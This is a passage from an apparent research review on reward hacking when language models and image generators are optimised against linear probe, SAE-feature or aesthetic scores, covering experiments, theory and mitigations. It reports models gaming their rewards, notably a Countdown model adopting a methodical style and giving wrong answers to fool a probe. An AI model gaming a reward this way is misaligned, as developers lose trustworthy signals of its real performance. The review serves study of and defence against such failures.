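| Responses with at least three markers | 15.1% | 100% |
| Wrong responses with at least three markers | 12.5% | 100% |
| Correlation between markers and correctness | 0.32 | 0.03 |

The probe was trained on responses from the verifier-trained model. In those responses, the markers were associated with correct answers, and only one wrong response in eight had three or more of them. The data therefore contained few examples of bad arithmetic in a methodical style, so it did little to make the probe separate the style from the arithmetic. Training on the probe's score then spread the style to every response.

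Some of the fall in correlation from 0.32 to 0.03 is mechanical. When every response has at least three markers, the count varies less, which limits how strongly it can correlate with anything. The rise from 12.5% to 100% among wrong responses is better evidence, but the counts don't establish that the phrases themselves raise the probe's score. Deleting the phrases from wrong solutions and scoring the solutions again would test that.

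One of the wrong answers is worth working through. The numbers were 62, 58, 89 and 68, and the target was 25. The model from run B opened with "Let me analyze this step by step", as its responses always did, and eventually answered

(62 − 58) × (89 − 68) = 4 × 21 = 84

The answer used each number once but got the wrong total. With a plus sign in the middle instead of a multiplication sign, it would have given 4 + 21 = 25. The verifier scores the plus version 1 and the multiplication version 0.1. The probe is read before the model writes the answer, so it gives both versions the same score if the reasoning before them is the same.

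This seems to be a serious flaw in the reward, separate from style. It does little harm in selection, where the model is unchanged and its answer usually follows from its reasoning. In training, however, a model loses no reward if its answers stop following from its reasoning.

Yeung and Ramaswamy also conclude that optimisation partly turned the probe's direction from an indicator of correctness into a way of influencing it. They repeated the steering test on the final model of run A, and at one of three strengths, pushing along the probe's direction gave accuracy 8 points higher than a random push. A second direction, which also predicted correctness but had played no part in the reward, showed no such advantage. The evidence is thin. Accuracy was 23.7% with no push, 25.3% with a push along the probe's direction and 17.0% with a random push, so most of the 8 points came from the harm that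 the random push did. With about 100 partial solutions per condition, the whole difference could be noise.

### Keeping the verifier in the reward

Yeung and Ramaswamy tried two compromises, both starting from the same model as run B, and proposed another. The simplest was to multiply the scores:

reward = verifier score × probe score

A wrong answer with a probe score of 0.99 gets a reward of at most 0.099, while a correct answer with a probe score of 0.5 gets 0.5. The collapse did not occur. The first answer was fully correct 61.1% of the time, compared with 58.3% for training on the verifier alone (in a slightly different test from the one that gave 55.0%). The gain is not statistically significant if each puzzle counts once, and Yeung and Ramaswamy don't claim it as an improvement.

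Yeung and Ramaswamy also used the probe to select responses during training. The model wrote eight responses to each puzzle, the probe picked four, and only those four contributed to the update, with the verifier's score as their reward. First-answer accuracy was 59.8%, again not a significant gain. The average number of answers per response fell from 1.83 to 0.91, which they describe as learning to commit early and get it right, but an average of 0.91 means that at least 9% of responses contained no answer. They also trace the habit of giving several answers to a mismatch in how their evaluation code recognised the end of a response, so it is hard to know how much to read into the drop.

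The proposal they did not test uses the probe as a baseline. Reinforcement learning usually compares a response's reward with an estimate of what the model would typically earn, and strengthens the response if it did better. Here the estimate would be the average probe score of the other responses to the same puzzle. Suppose that average is 0.4. A correct response, which earns 1, is then 0.6 above the baseline, and a wrong one that earns 0.1 is 0.3 below it. If the model learned to fool the probe and the average rose to 0.99, the correct response would be 0.01 above the baseline and the wrong one 0.89 below it. The gap between them is 0.9 in both cases, so the model gains nothing by fooling the probe. There is also no reason to expect this method to produce a better model than the usual training on the verifier. An accurate probe might make training less noisy, but one with badly inflated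 scores could make it noisier.

Yeung and Ramaswamy conclude from these results that, in general, outcomes improve as the probe has less direct influence on the training signal. Their experiments fit this rule, but the verifier could explain the results equally well, because all three compromises keep it in the reward and the version that failed left it out. Developers want feature rewards mainly for tasks that have no verifier. Yeung and Ramaswamy argue that their compromises become more important in such tasks, but none of the three can run without a verifier. The only part of their advice that still applies to those tasks is to use the probe for selection.

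Keeping a correctness term isn't always enough, either. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, describes an agent whose reward was a weighted sum that rewarded certain behaviours whether or not the answer was correct. By step 1,302 the reward was still rising while accuracy fell. The guide argues that changing the weights would only move the problem, and recommends rewarding the behaviours only when the answer is correct, much as the product of probe and verifier does. But the GSM8K run that added SAE features with a weight of 0.1 did no visible harm, so a small enough bonus may be tolerable, at least for a few hundred steps.

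*Drop the Act* (Parekh and Goyal, 2026) is a larger test of using a probe to filter a verifier's reward. It used models of 7 and 8 billion parameters that often keep reasoning after they have reached an answer. To find the unnecessary steps, Parekh and Goyal interrupted the base model's reasoning at every step and made it answer at once. They counted any step after the first correct answer as padding. They trained a probe to recognise padding in the base model's activations, then ran reinforcement learning in which a correct response earned its reward only if the probe's average estimate of padding stayed below a threshold.

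The filter mostly worked. GPT-4.1, using a written rubric and without seeing the probe's scores, judged 73% of the filtered model's programming responses to be free of the problem, compared with 49% for a model trained without the filter. Accuracy on grade-school mathematics was 83.0% with the filter and 77.8% without it, and accuracy on a general knowledge test was 62.4% for both. On programming problems, the filtered model was ahead at its best point during training, but by the end it solved 24 of 131 problems and the unfiltered model solved 28. The difference is small, and Parekh and Goyal ran each condition only once, but the loss could plausibly be real. In the unfiltered model, the most heavily padded third of programming responses was correct about 33% of the time and the least padded third about 9%, so the filter would have withheld the reward from many correct programs.

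### Selection can fail as well

The rule that reading is safe has exceptions. In Guo and colleagues' comparisons, using Math-Shepherd to choose among more samples made accuracy worse. Another exception comes from a robotics paper presented at a workshop of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. Its title, *When Internal Feedback Goodharts*, refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people make it a target. The paper studied Octo-Base, a model that controls a robot arm by generating short sequences of movements, in a simulator called SimplerEnv. An SAE trained on the model's activations had features that tracked the task and its phases, and in a small pilot some of them were associated with success.

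The researchers built a reward from such features and used it to rerank candidate movements, without any training. The reranker easily found movements with much higher rewards than randomly chosen ones, but the robot succeeded in only one of four test episodes. It also succeeded once with reranking by random features and once with movements picked at random. Octo-Base on its own succeeded in all four episodes, and the researchers' manual sampler, without reranking, succeeded in three.

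With only four episodes, chance would produce a gap of one success to three about a quarter of the time even if SAE reranking and the manual sampler were equally good. The tie with random features is also ambiguous. It suggests that reranking itself disrupted the robot's movements and the SAE reward failed to make up for it, which is a milder conclusion than that the reward led to worse movements. The study is a useful warning that an SAE reward can rise without any benefit, but it can't show how often that happens.

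Robot control may also be a harder case for selection than text. Best-of-n picks once from complete answers, while a reranker in a control loop picks repeatedly. Each choice changes the robot's situation for the next one, and errors can add up.

### Why one experiment failed and another succeeded

The hallucination study by Prasad and colleagues is the obvious counterexample to the critics' position. Probes supplied the main part of the reward, with no verifier in the training loop, and the model improved. The two experiments differ in almost every respect.

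| | Countdown | Hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Gemma-3-12B-IT |
| Task | Solve an arithmetic puzzle | Correct or retract a doubtful claim |
| What the probe reads | One token, before the answer | The whole correction or retraction |
| Other reward terms | A weak KL penalty | Checks on legibility and specificity, limits on the probe score, a balance between corrections and retractions, a KL penalty |
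| Copy of the model that the probe reads | Reloaded each round from the latest checkpoint | The original, frozen throughout |
| Result | Accuracy fell by more than half | Success on flagged false claims rose from 17% to 52% |

The amount of training doesn't explain the difference. Prasad and colleagues trained for 360 steps with batches of 32,768, while the Countdown runs went wrong within 100 steps with batches of 128, although the Countdown runs used ten times the learning rate.

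Model size might matter, since Gemma has 24 times as many parameters and a larger model may represent truth more separately from style. Yeung and Ramaswamy repeated only the selection experiments at 1.5 billion parameters, so it is still unclear whether training on the probe fails in larger models.

The tasks also offered different shortcuts. Much of Gemma's improvement came from retractions, which it could already write but rarely did. In Countdown, the model had to get better at arithmetic, which was harder to learn than a methodical tone. If that explains the different results, the same probe method could be safe for one skill and unsafe for another.

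The extra reward terms would probably not have prevented the reward hacking in the Countdown runs. Prasad and colleagues' checks would exclude gibberish and vagueness, but the Countdown model hacked the reward by giving a wrong equation after a tidy, numbered argument, which is both legible and specific.

The probes' training data may matter more. Gemini graded roughly 514,000 corrections for Prasad and colleagues, and 73% were failed fixes, which looked like corrections but left the error in place. Their correction probe had to learn to tell these from real corrections. The Countdown probe had far fewer examples of a good style with a bad answer, and it never read the answer.

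The last difference is which copy of the model each probe read. Prasad and colleagues used the same copy throughout, whereas Yeung and Ramaswamy replaced theirs with the latest version of the model after each round of training. Any change that training made to the activations therefore affected the probe's readings in the next round, so the model could raise its score by representing the same text differently. The marker counts suggest that much of the cheating was in the text, but some of it may have been in the activations. Running the final responses through the original checkpoint would separate the two. If the probe still scored them near 0.99, the text alone would be enough to produce the high score, and a permanently frozen copy would not have prevented the failure.

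## Why a rising linear score can stop tracking the goal

The obvious suspect is the linear form itself. A weighted sum is a crude summary of what people want, and a more flexible reward might follow the goal for longer. But a score and a goal can come apart for at least four reasons, and only one of them has to do with straight lines:

- The score omits something people care about. A reward for accuracy and tone ignores whether a reply answers the question.
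- A feature accompanies the goal without contributing to it, as a methodical style accompanied correct answers in the Countdown experiments.
- The goal bends where the score stays straight. A little confidence improves a reply and a lot of it grates, but a positive weight rewards every increase equally.
- A feature changes its meaning in outputs unlike the probe's training data.

A curved reward could follow a curved goal. It would be just as exposed to omissions, accidental correlations and changes of meaning.

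### A straight score and a bent goal

A simple model, invented here for illustration, can be solved exactly and shows what the bend does. Suppose the features of the base model's outputs follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each feature varies and how strongly the features vary together. Steering at strength s multiplies the probability of each output by exp(s w·φ) and rescales the results to sum to 1. Reinforcement learning that perfectly solved the usual KL-penalised objective would produce the same distribution, with s = 1/β.

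Reweighting a Gaussian in this way slides it along without changing its shape:

mean of the features = sΣw

gain in the score = s wᵀΣw

KL divergence = s²wᵀΣw/2

Suppose first that the goal is also linear, with weights v that differ from w. Its gain is s vᵀΣw, where vᵀΣw is the covariance between the goal and the score among the base model's outputs. If that covariance is positive, the goal keeps rising as the developer steers harder, though badly chosen weights make it rise more slowly.

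If we subtract (λ/2)|φ|² from the goal, extreme features of any kind count against an output. As an example, we use uncorrelated features with variance 1 (Σ = I), w = (0.8, 0.6), v = (1, 0) and λ = 0.2. The mean moves to (0.8s, 0.6s), whose squared length is s², so the goal changes by 0.8s − 0.1s².

| Strength s | KL (nats) | Gain in score | Gain in linear goal | Gain in bent goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
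| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| 6 | 18 | 6 | 4.8 | 1.2 |
| 8 | 32 | 8 | 6.4 | 0 |
| 10 | 50 | 10 | 8.0 | −2.0 |

The bent goal peaks at s = 4, which is 8 nats from the base model. By 32 nats the gain has disappeared, although the score has risen by 8, and nothing in the score marks the turning point. Better weights would only delay the decline. With w = v, the goal peaks at s = 5 and the gain disappears at s = 10. At KL divergence D, the goal gains 0.8√(2D) − 0.2D, so the benefit grows with the square root of D while the harm grows in proportion to D. Researchers have measured curves of roughly this shape with ordinary reward models.

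Selection seldom reaches the peak. In this model, the best of 64 samples has an average score of about 2.3, and an average of 4 would take nearly 20,000 samples. Real rewards can fail with far fewer samples. Accuracy with Math-Shepherd was already falling at 16 samples. These results also depend heavily on the Gaussian assumption, because heavy-tailed errors in a score can stop even a linear goal from improving.

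### Features that accompany the goal

In the Gaussian model, a feature that only correlates with the goal does no harm under reweighting. Reweighting selects among outputs the base model could have written, so it preserves the correlations in those outputs. A steering vector does not guarantee this, because it moves the features along w rather than Σw.

In another invented case, readers value accuracy and mildly dislike a confident tone, so v = (1, −0.5). In the base model's outputs, the two features each have variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. The developer scores only confidence, so w = (0, 1).

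- Reweighting moves the mean to s(0.8, 1), and the goal changes by 0.8s − 0.5s = +0.3s.
- Adding αw moves the features by α(0, 1), and the goal changes by −0.5α.

The Countdown probe was good for selecting answers but bad for training. One plausible reason is that reinforcement learning starts out close to reweighting the model's original outputs, but after enough updates nothing guarantees that the score still correlates with the goal.

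How good would a proxy have to be to rule this out? Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave a strict answer. They compare policies, meaning rules that set the probability of each action or output. A proxy and a goal are hackable if there are two policies π and π′ for which

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) but J_goal(π) > J_goal(π′)

where J is the expected reward. Their first theorem covers any set of policies that contains an open set, which roughly means that a developer can nudge the probabilities a little in every direction. On such a set, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all the policies exactly as the goal does, or if one of the two rates every policy the same.

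The proof uses the fact that a policy's expected reward is always a linear function of how often the policy visits each state and takes each action there. If two linear functions have gradients that point in different directions, some small step raises one and lowers the other. This holds for any reward function, including a large neural network that is not linear in the features, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer a more complicated reward to a weighted sum.

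Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definition with a cleaning robot. The goal gives 1 point for each of three rooms cleaned, while the proxy gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and none for the kitchen. If the robot must either clean a room or skip it, the proxy and the goal never rank two choices in opposite orders. They can if the robot may randomise. A robot that cleans only the attic, half the time, scores 0.5 on both measures. One that always cleans only the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy and 1 on the goal, so the proxy ranks it lower even though it does better on the goal.

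Skalse and colleagues proved that, for any finite set of policies, every goal has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. (*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the theorem by adding the condition that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line.) Best-of-n with n = 1, 4, 16 or 64 is a finite set of four policies. When Guo and colleagues used their own reward to choose among Llama-3.1-8B's solutions, accuracy rose with each increase in n, so the reward was unhackable on those four policies and those problems. With Math-Shepherd and Llama-3.2-3B, accuracy did not rise at every step. A developer with a verifier can check directly whether a reward is unhackable on a given set of policies and problems, which is probably the most practical use of the result.

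The theorem is easy to over-read as a warning about training. Skalse and colleagues themselves write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Their definition also counts harmless disagreements, such as a policy that scores badly on the proxy and very well on the goal but that no optimiser would find. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) argues that a good definition should separate reasonable proxies from rewards that are clearly unrelated to the goal. Skalse and colleagues' first theorem can't do that, because it puts a probe with an AUC of 0.98 in the same category as a random score. A developer choosing between the two needs to know how far each can be optimised before performance on the goal falls.

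### What the score leaves out

Omitting features from a reward causes harm when improving one thing uses up resources that another needs. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes a world with L attributes and a robot whose proxy counts only some of them. People's utility rises with every attribute, while the proxy rises with every attribute it counts. A resource constraint limits how high the attributes can go together, and each attribute has a minimum value.

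Their first theorem says that if optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its floor. Otherwise the robot could trade a little of that attribute for more of one that the proxy includes. The floor may be tolerable, but the second theorem gives two conditions under which the result is disastrous. First, moving far enough in any direction must make the world either impossible or bad. (Formally, for any level of utility, the feasible states with at least that utility must form a compact set.) Second, at least one omitted attribute must have a low enough floor. Then, for any level of utility, however low, optimising the proxy eventually takes the world below it.

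Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The proxy is based on revenue and engagement. Suppose the system starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), values chosen here for easy arithmetic, and shifts effort evenly from the last two attributes to the first two.

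| State | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 7, 7) | 2 | 16 |
| (5, 5, 5, 5) | 10 | 20 |
| (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimising the proxy helps at first, because the system began with too little revenue and engagement. Past a certain point, further gains in what the proxy counts are outweighed by losses in what it leaves out. This reversal happens because the constraint is curved, even though the goal in this example is exactly linear and the proxy gives the right weight to everything it counts.

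It is less clear whether text generation obeys such a constraint. Replies have limited length and small models have limited capacity, but a more accurate answer doesn't have to be less polite. Prasad and colleagues' model made fewer false claims with little sign of damage elsewhere. The theorem also assumes that the robot can optimise for an unlimited time, which no developer allows. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the problem disappears if the robot can hold the omitted attributes constant, as long as the proxy correctly values the included attributes when the omitted ones are at those levels. They concede that this is hard when the set of omitted attributes is large and unknown.

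Limits on which feature values are achievable can make the goal decline even when the score includes every feature the goal depends on. Suppose accuracy (φ₁) takes twice as much effort as confidence (φ₂), so that 2φ₁ + φ₂ can be at most 11, and neither feature can be negative. The linear score still has weights (0.8, 0.6), and the goal is linear and counts only accuracy. Starting from (0, 0), the steepest climb reaches the limit at (4, 3), where the score is 5 and the goal is 4. From there, the score can rise further only by trading accuracy for confidence. Moving along the limit raises it to 6.6 at (0, 11), where the goal is 0.

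This invented example follows an explanation by Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. The visit counts that policies can achieve form a solid with flat faces, and the proxy and the goal are both linear functions of those counts. An optimiser raising the proxy moves through the interior until it reaches a face, then has to turn along it, and the goal may fall in the new direction. The Gaussian features above had no such faces, so a linear goal kept rising. In Karwowski and colleagues' experiments, which used random pairs of proxies and goals in small simulated environments, the goal rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases. That is common enough to worry about, but a misaligned linear proxy doesn't have to fail.

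They also derived a rule for stopping before the goal declines. If θ is the largest plausible angle between the proxy's direction and the goal's, the developer stops when the score gained per unit of distance drops below sin θ times the length of the proxy's weight vector. In the example, the angle is 37° and the threshold is 0.6. The score rises at a rate of 1 before the limit and only 0.18 along it, so the rule stops at (4, 3). The rule prevented every decline in their tests, but it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it must be safe for every goal within the angle. If the goal's weights had been (0.28, 0.96), also 37° from the proxy's, continuing along the limit would have raised the goal from 4.0 to 10.6.

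Even a complete list of features does not guarantee safety. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) extends Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's framework to an agent that cares about all the same attributes as people, and finds conditions under which catastrophic proxies can still exist. In another of the paper's examples, the world has a single dimension, and the proxy is highest at the state people rate lowest. As optimisation gets stronger, the probabilities shift back and forth before settling on that state. These results show that such proxies are possible, but not how often a developer would encounter one.

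### Features that change their meaning

These results all assume that a feature always measures the same thing. A probe's reading is less dependable, because a developer knows what it means only for outputs like the labelled ones. Skalse and colleagues cite a robot that was supposed to grasp an object. In ordinary footage, looking like a grasp was good evidence of a grasp, but the robot fooled the learned reward by placing itself between the object and the camera.

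A linear score makes this worse because it has no ceiling. If all the labelled examples have readings between −3 and 3, an output with a reading of 30 gets ten times the highest score in the data, even though no labelled example shows what a reading of 30 means. Prasad and colleagues clipped their probe scores, which removes the incentive to go that far. But clipping doesn't help when readings below the cap no longer mean what they did in the labelled examples, and a nonlinear scorer can also be badly wrong outside its training data.

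This cause is also the hardest to find in advance. Labelling more ordinary outputs can improve the weights or reveal a missing feature, but it provides little information about outputs that only steering produces.

### Matching the features instead of maximising them

The best evidence that linear scores are not inherently at fault is an older result that depends on them. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to train a system to drive without having to write down how much a safe distance matters compared with speed or staying in lane. They assumed that the expert's true reward is w*·φ, with known features and unknown weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1. Instead of maximising a guess at the reward, their method looks for a policy whose average features μ are close to the expert's, μ_E. (For a task with many steps, these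 are discounted totals.) If the distance between them is at most ε, then

|w*·μ − w*·μ_E| ≤ |w*| |μ − μ_E| ≤ ε

The bound holds for every permitted w*, so it applies even when the weights are unknown. Suppose that expert replies average (0.90, 0.40) on accuracy and confidence, and a model's replies average (0.88, 0.45). The distance between them is 0.054, so the model's value is within 0.054 of the experts' whether people care about accuracy, confidence or some mixture. Maximising a guessed reward has no such guarantee. The climb that ended at (0, 11) lost all the value, even though it followed weights only 37° from the right ones.

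In each round, the algorithm finds the linear reward weights under which the expert beats all the policies found so far by the widest margin, then trains a new policy to maximise that reward. Once the margin is at most ε, it mixes the policies to get as close as possible to the expert's feature averages. Any single reward may be badly wrong, but if a policy overshoots on one feature, a later round can correct this by giving that feature a negative weight. Abbeel and Ng note that the method doesn't need to recover the true reward and may never do so.

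The model only becomes about as good as the expert, and someone must supply the expert's outputs. The guarantee also weakens when the features can't express the whole goal. Abbeel and Ng show that the extra loss is then at most proportional to the largest error at any point. This bound is reassuring when driving features miss only minor preferences, but in text, one sentence in a thousand may do most of the harm, so the largest error could be enormous and the bound useless. A goal that is nonlinear in the features causes a related problem, because its value depends on their spread as well as their average.

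*Matching Features, Not Tokens* (2026) applies a similar idea to language models. A frozen network computes features for a real continuation of a text and for several continuations by the model, and reinforcement learning rewards the model for bringing the features of its continuations closer to those of the real one. This suits tasks with plenty of good examples, but is less help to a developer who wants answers better than any in the data.

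### How strongly to steer

Someone who steers with a fixed vector has to decide how far to push. Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024), in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, derived how the benefit and the harm grow with the strength r. They rate behaviour from −1 (always misaligned) to +1 (always aligned). If the steering changes the last layer in a direction that cleanly separates aligned answers from misaligned ones, then

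behaviour ≥ tanh(ar + arctanh(B₀))

where B₀ is the behaviour without steering and a depends on how wide the separation is. Take a = 0.5 and a model that gives aligned answers a quarter of the time, so that B₀ = −0.5. At r = 2.5 the bound is about +0.6, which means aligned answers at least 80% of the time. The curve rises almost in a straight line at first and flattens as it nears +1.

The harm falls on unrelated questions. Wolf and colleagues measure helpfulness as the probability of a correct answer, and they assume that steering pushes the logits (the raw scores behind the probabilities) of the likely answers up or down at random. Suppose that the correct answer has a probability of 50% and two wrong ones have 25% each. Pushing one wrong answer's logit up by 0.5 and the other's down by 0.5 lowers the correct answer to 47%. Doubling both pushes lowers it to 39%, a loss more than three times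 as large. The average of eˣ and e⁻ˣ is about 1 + x²/2, so small pushes nearly cancel and the harm starts out quadratic. The same term appears in their bound:

P(correct) ≤ P₀ / (P₀ + (1 − P₀) · α(1 − ε)(1 + c²r²/2))

P₀ is the probability without steering, c sets how fast the harm grows, ε is the small probability of an answer outside the T most likely ones, and α, between 0 and 1, measures how tight the bound is.

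A gain that starts out linear and a harm that starts out quadratic produce the same rise and fall as the bent goal in the Gaussian example. Here, though, the harm is to a quality that the steering vector was never meant to represent. A developer therefore can't tell from the curve alone whether the cause is an omitted feature or a bent goal.

Wolf and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 13B, using vectors for harmful and racist behaviour and their opposites. A steering strength of 2.5 was enough to change the sign of the behaviour score in every case, and it only moderately reduced performance on multiple-choice knowledge questions. Performance on programming problems also peaked near zero strength and fell parabolically as the strength moved away from zero.

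The measurements support the claim about gentle steering better than the theorem does. In the results, α was at most 0.5, so the bound on helpfulness starts well above the model's true level. With the fitted values of c (0.33 to 0.66), the bound falls below that level only at strengths of about 2 to 4. It also holds only with probability 1 − 2/T, or 80% for T = 10. The values of a that fitted the behaviour curves (0.5 to 3) were mostly several times larger than those estimated from the model's last layer (0.1 to 0.4). The shape of the trade-off looks right, but a developer still has to find the best strength by trial.

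A fixed vector also pushes just as hard on an output that already shows the target behaviour. The method of Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas, which moves SAE features of the attention queries towards a prototype, avoids this. With two prototypes, c₁ for the target and c₂ for the alternative, the log-odds of the target are a linear score, whose gradient is always 2(c₁ − c₂). The method climbs the logarithm of the target's probability P instead, and the gradient of that is

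2(1 − P)(c₁ − c₂)

When P is 0.5 the step is half its full size, and when P is 0.99 it is a hundredth, but its direction stays the same. The method stops once the gradient is close to zero. This limits how far the method pushes an unbounded score, but doesn't change where the score's maximum lies. The safety comes from stopping early, because features far beyond c₁, on the side away from c₂, would get an even higher P than the prototype.

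Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas compared success with distribution shift, which they measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the steered and unsteered next-token probabilities. This divergence is 0 for identical distributions and at most 0.69 nats. On a path-planning task, steering the residual stream more strongly soon caused large shifts with little extra success, while steering the queries achieved similar success with much smaller shifts. They also ran several methods on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. The results below give each method's score, which is the share of truthful answers multiplied by the share of informative ones, followed by its mean shift.

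| Method | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 67.5% | 73.7% |
| Fixed vector, residual stream | 69.1%, shift 0.107 | 75.7%, shift 0.064 |
| Fixed vector, queries | 70.8%, shift 0.031 | 78.7%, shift 0.082 |
| Gradient steps, queries | 74.1%, shift 0.002 | 79.3%, shift 0.001 |

Gradient steps gave the best scores and by far the smallest shifts. The choice of queries can't fully explain this, because on Llama the fixed query vector shifted the outputs more than the fixed residual vector did. It probably matters more that the gradient's push fades. These runs used raw queries without an SAE, so they provide no evidence about sparse features. A weaker fixed vector might also have compared better.

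The path-planning results are also mixed. The model had to write a route through a grid, and a program checked it. When the target was the safest route, Qwen succeeded 15.2% of the time with gradient steps on sparse query features and 4.2% with a fixed residual vector. The gradient steps also halved its share of invalid routes compared with the residual vector. But a fixed vector in the same sparse query features reached 14.2% success, and on the other two models residual steering produced fewer invalid routes than the gradient steps did.

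One variant added a penalty for moving the features away from their starting point. The task was to steer feedback on students' code towards one of six cognitive levels, such as remembering or creating, and the base model tended to evaluate. With the penalty, GPT-4o classed 73% to 80% of the outputs as evaluation whichever level was the target, and the average success rate fell from 25.4% to 18.3%. The penalty kept the features close to where they began, so it mostly preserved the tendency that the steering was supposed to change.

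## What over-optimised outputs look like and how to detect them

Finding the best steering strength by trial and error only works if someone notices when the outputs start to get worse. This decline is easiest to study in images, because people can judge them at a glance and one widely used image reward is clearly linear.

### A linear score for beauty

The LAION aesthetic scorer predicts the rating out of ten that people would give an image (Schuhmann, 2022, *LAION-Aesthetics*). CLIP, a frozen network that OpenAI trained to match images with captions, converts the image into an embedding, and a linear model fitted to human ratings converts the embedding into a score. Schuhmann also tried nonlinear models, which predicted the ratings slightly more accurately, but kept the linear one because it seemed to pick better-looking pictures when it ranked images from the web.

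The code is easy to misread because it calls the scorer an MLP, a kind of network that is normally nonlinear. IQA-PyTorch's *Source code for pyiqa.archs.laion_aes_arch* has five layers in a row, with the nonlinear steps between them disabled. Five linear layers are equivalent to one, so the score is

r(x) = w·e(x)/|e(x)| + b

where e(x) is the CLIP embedding and b is a constant. Dividing by |e(x)| gives every embedding a length of 1. The score therefore can't exceed |w| + b, and the only way to raise it is to turn the embedding towards w.

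Ordinary pictures rarely score very high. Of 2.37 billion web images, about 12 million scored at least 6, 3 million at least 6.25 and 625,000 at least 6.5. Optimisers have reached scores of 8.1 and 8.9. If the number of web images kept falling nearly fivefold with every quarter point, about 25 would reach 8.1 and probably none would reach 8.9.

### Pushing the aesthetic score up

FLUX, an image generator, can turn random noise into a picture in a single step. The noise is a list of 65,536 numbers, each drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. In *Moment- and Power-Spectrum-Based Gaussianity Regularization for Text-to-Image Models*, Hwang, Kim and Sung (2025) left the generator unchanged and used gradient ascent on the noise to raise the aesthetic scores of pictures whose prompts named animals. Two held-out scorers, ImageReward and HPSv2, estimated how much people would like each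 picture as a response to its prompt.

| Steps | Aesthetic score (optimised) | ImageReward | HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.99 | 0.83 | 0.296 |
| 100 | 6.39 | 0.40 | 0.273 |
| 200 | 7.02 | 0.41 | 0.268 |
| 300 | 7.42 | 0.34 | 0.265 |
| 500 | 8.11 | 0.35 | 0.264 |

The pictures also developed cartoon-like artefacts. Most of the decline in the held-out scores came early, although Hwang and colleagues describe it as steady. The first 100 steps produced 89% of the fall in ImageReward and 73% of the fall in HPSv2, but only 19% of the rise in the aesthetic score. A check at step 100 would therefore have come after most of the decline, and anyone waiting for a suspiciously high aesthetic score would have noticed even later.

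Hwang and colleagues' explanation is that the noise no longer looks random. FLUX learned to make pictures from random numbers, and gradient ascent introduces patterns into those numbers. The usual remedy is a regulariser, a penalty that grows as the noise becomes less random. Simple regularisers check the numbers' mean and variance, which can miss obvious patterns. A list that alternates between +1 and −1, for example, has the right mean and variance but is completely regular. Hwang and colleagues therefore added a check on the power spectrum, which measures how strongly a list repeats at each frequency. Random noise has roughly equal power at every frequency, while the alternating list has all its power at one.

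The regularisers are best compared at about the same aesthetic score. These results are from step 500, except the last row, which is from step 400.

| What the regulariser checks | Aesthetic score | ImageReward | HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regulariser | 8.11 | 0.35 | 0.264 |
| Mean and variance | 8.14 | 0.42 | 0.274 |
| Covariance between neighbouring numbers | 8.08 | 0.64 | 0.283 |
| Length of the whole vector | 8.15 | 0.77 | 0.288 |
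| Kurtosis (how common extreme values are) | 8.05 | 0.80 | 0.292 |
| Mean, variance and power spectrum | 8.11 | 0.82 | 0.293 |

The new regulariser kept both held-out scores close to their starting values, though the much simpler kurtosis check did nearly as well. The aesthetic score is almost the same in every row, so it can't be used to detect which pictures have gone wrong. The regulariser's own value isn't a reliable test either, since Hwang and colleagues found that a low penalty doesn't guarantee that the noise is random.

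A follow-up, *Gradient Preconditioning for Efficient and Reliable Reward-Guided Generation* (Hwang and Sung, 2026), replaced the penalty with a hard constraint. Before each update, the method changes the gradient to the nearest vector whose frequencies, in every block of 16, have the average magnitude and power of random noise. It then does the same to the updated noise. In 200 steps, the aesthetic score rose from 5.99 to 8.91, while ImageReward went from 0.83 to 0.85 and HPSv2 from 0.296 to 0.299. Picking the best of 200 ordinary samples reached an aesthetic score of only 6.65.

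An extreme score is a reason to look at the outputs, but it doesn't prove that they are bad. Much of the damage in the unregularised run seems to have come from feeding the generator strange noise, and less from the linear score than the first table suggests. However, the evidence that the outputs kept their quality comes mostly from other models' scores, and people might judge the outputs at 8.91 more harshly than those models did.

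Hwang and Sung also varied the strength of the older penalties. As the covariance penalty became eight times stronger, HPSv2 rose from 0.261 to 0.298, but the aesthetic score stayed between 6.9 and 7.03. A developer could therefore have learned very little from the aesthetic score about how strong to make the penalty.

### Pictures that look alike

Earlier work trained the generator itself, which can damage a whole collection of pictures even when each one looks fine. In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which introduced DDPO, maximising the aesthetic score turned a model that made naturalistic images into one that made artistic drawings. Whether this counts as reward hacking depends on what the user wanted. A drawing might delight someone who asked for a picture of a cat, but it wouldn't please someone who needed a photograph. The aesthetic score is calculated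 without the prompt, so it can't account for this difference.

*Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation* (2023) describes AlignProp, a method that passes the reward's gradient back through the generator's steps. Passing the gradient through every step quickly led to over-optimisation and collapse, so AlignProp cuts it off at a random point.

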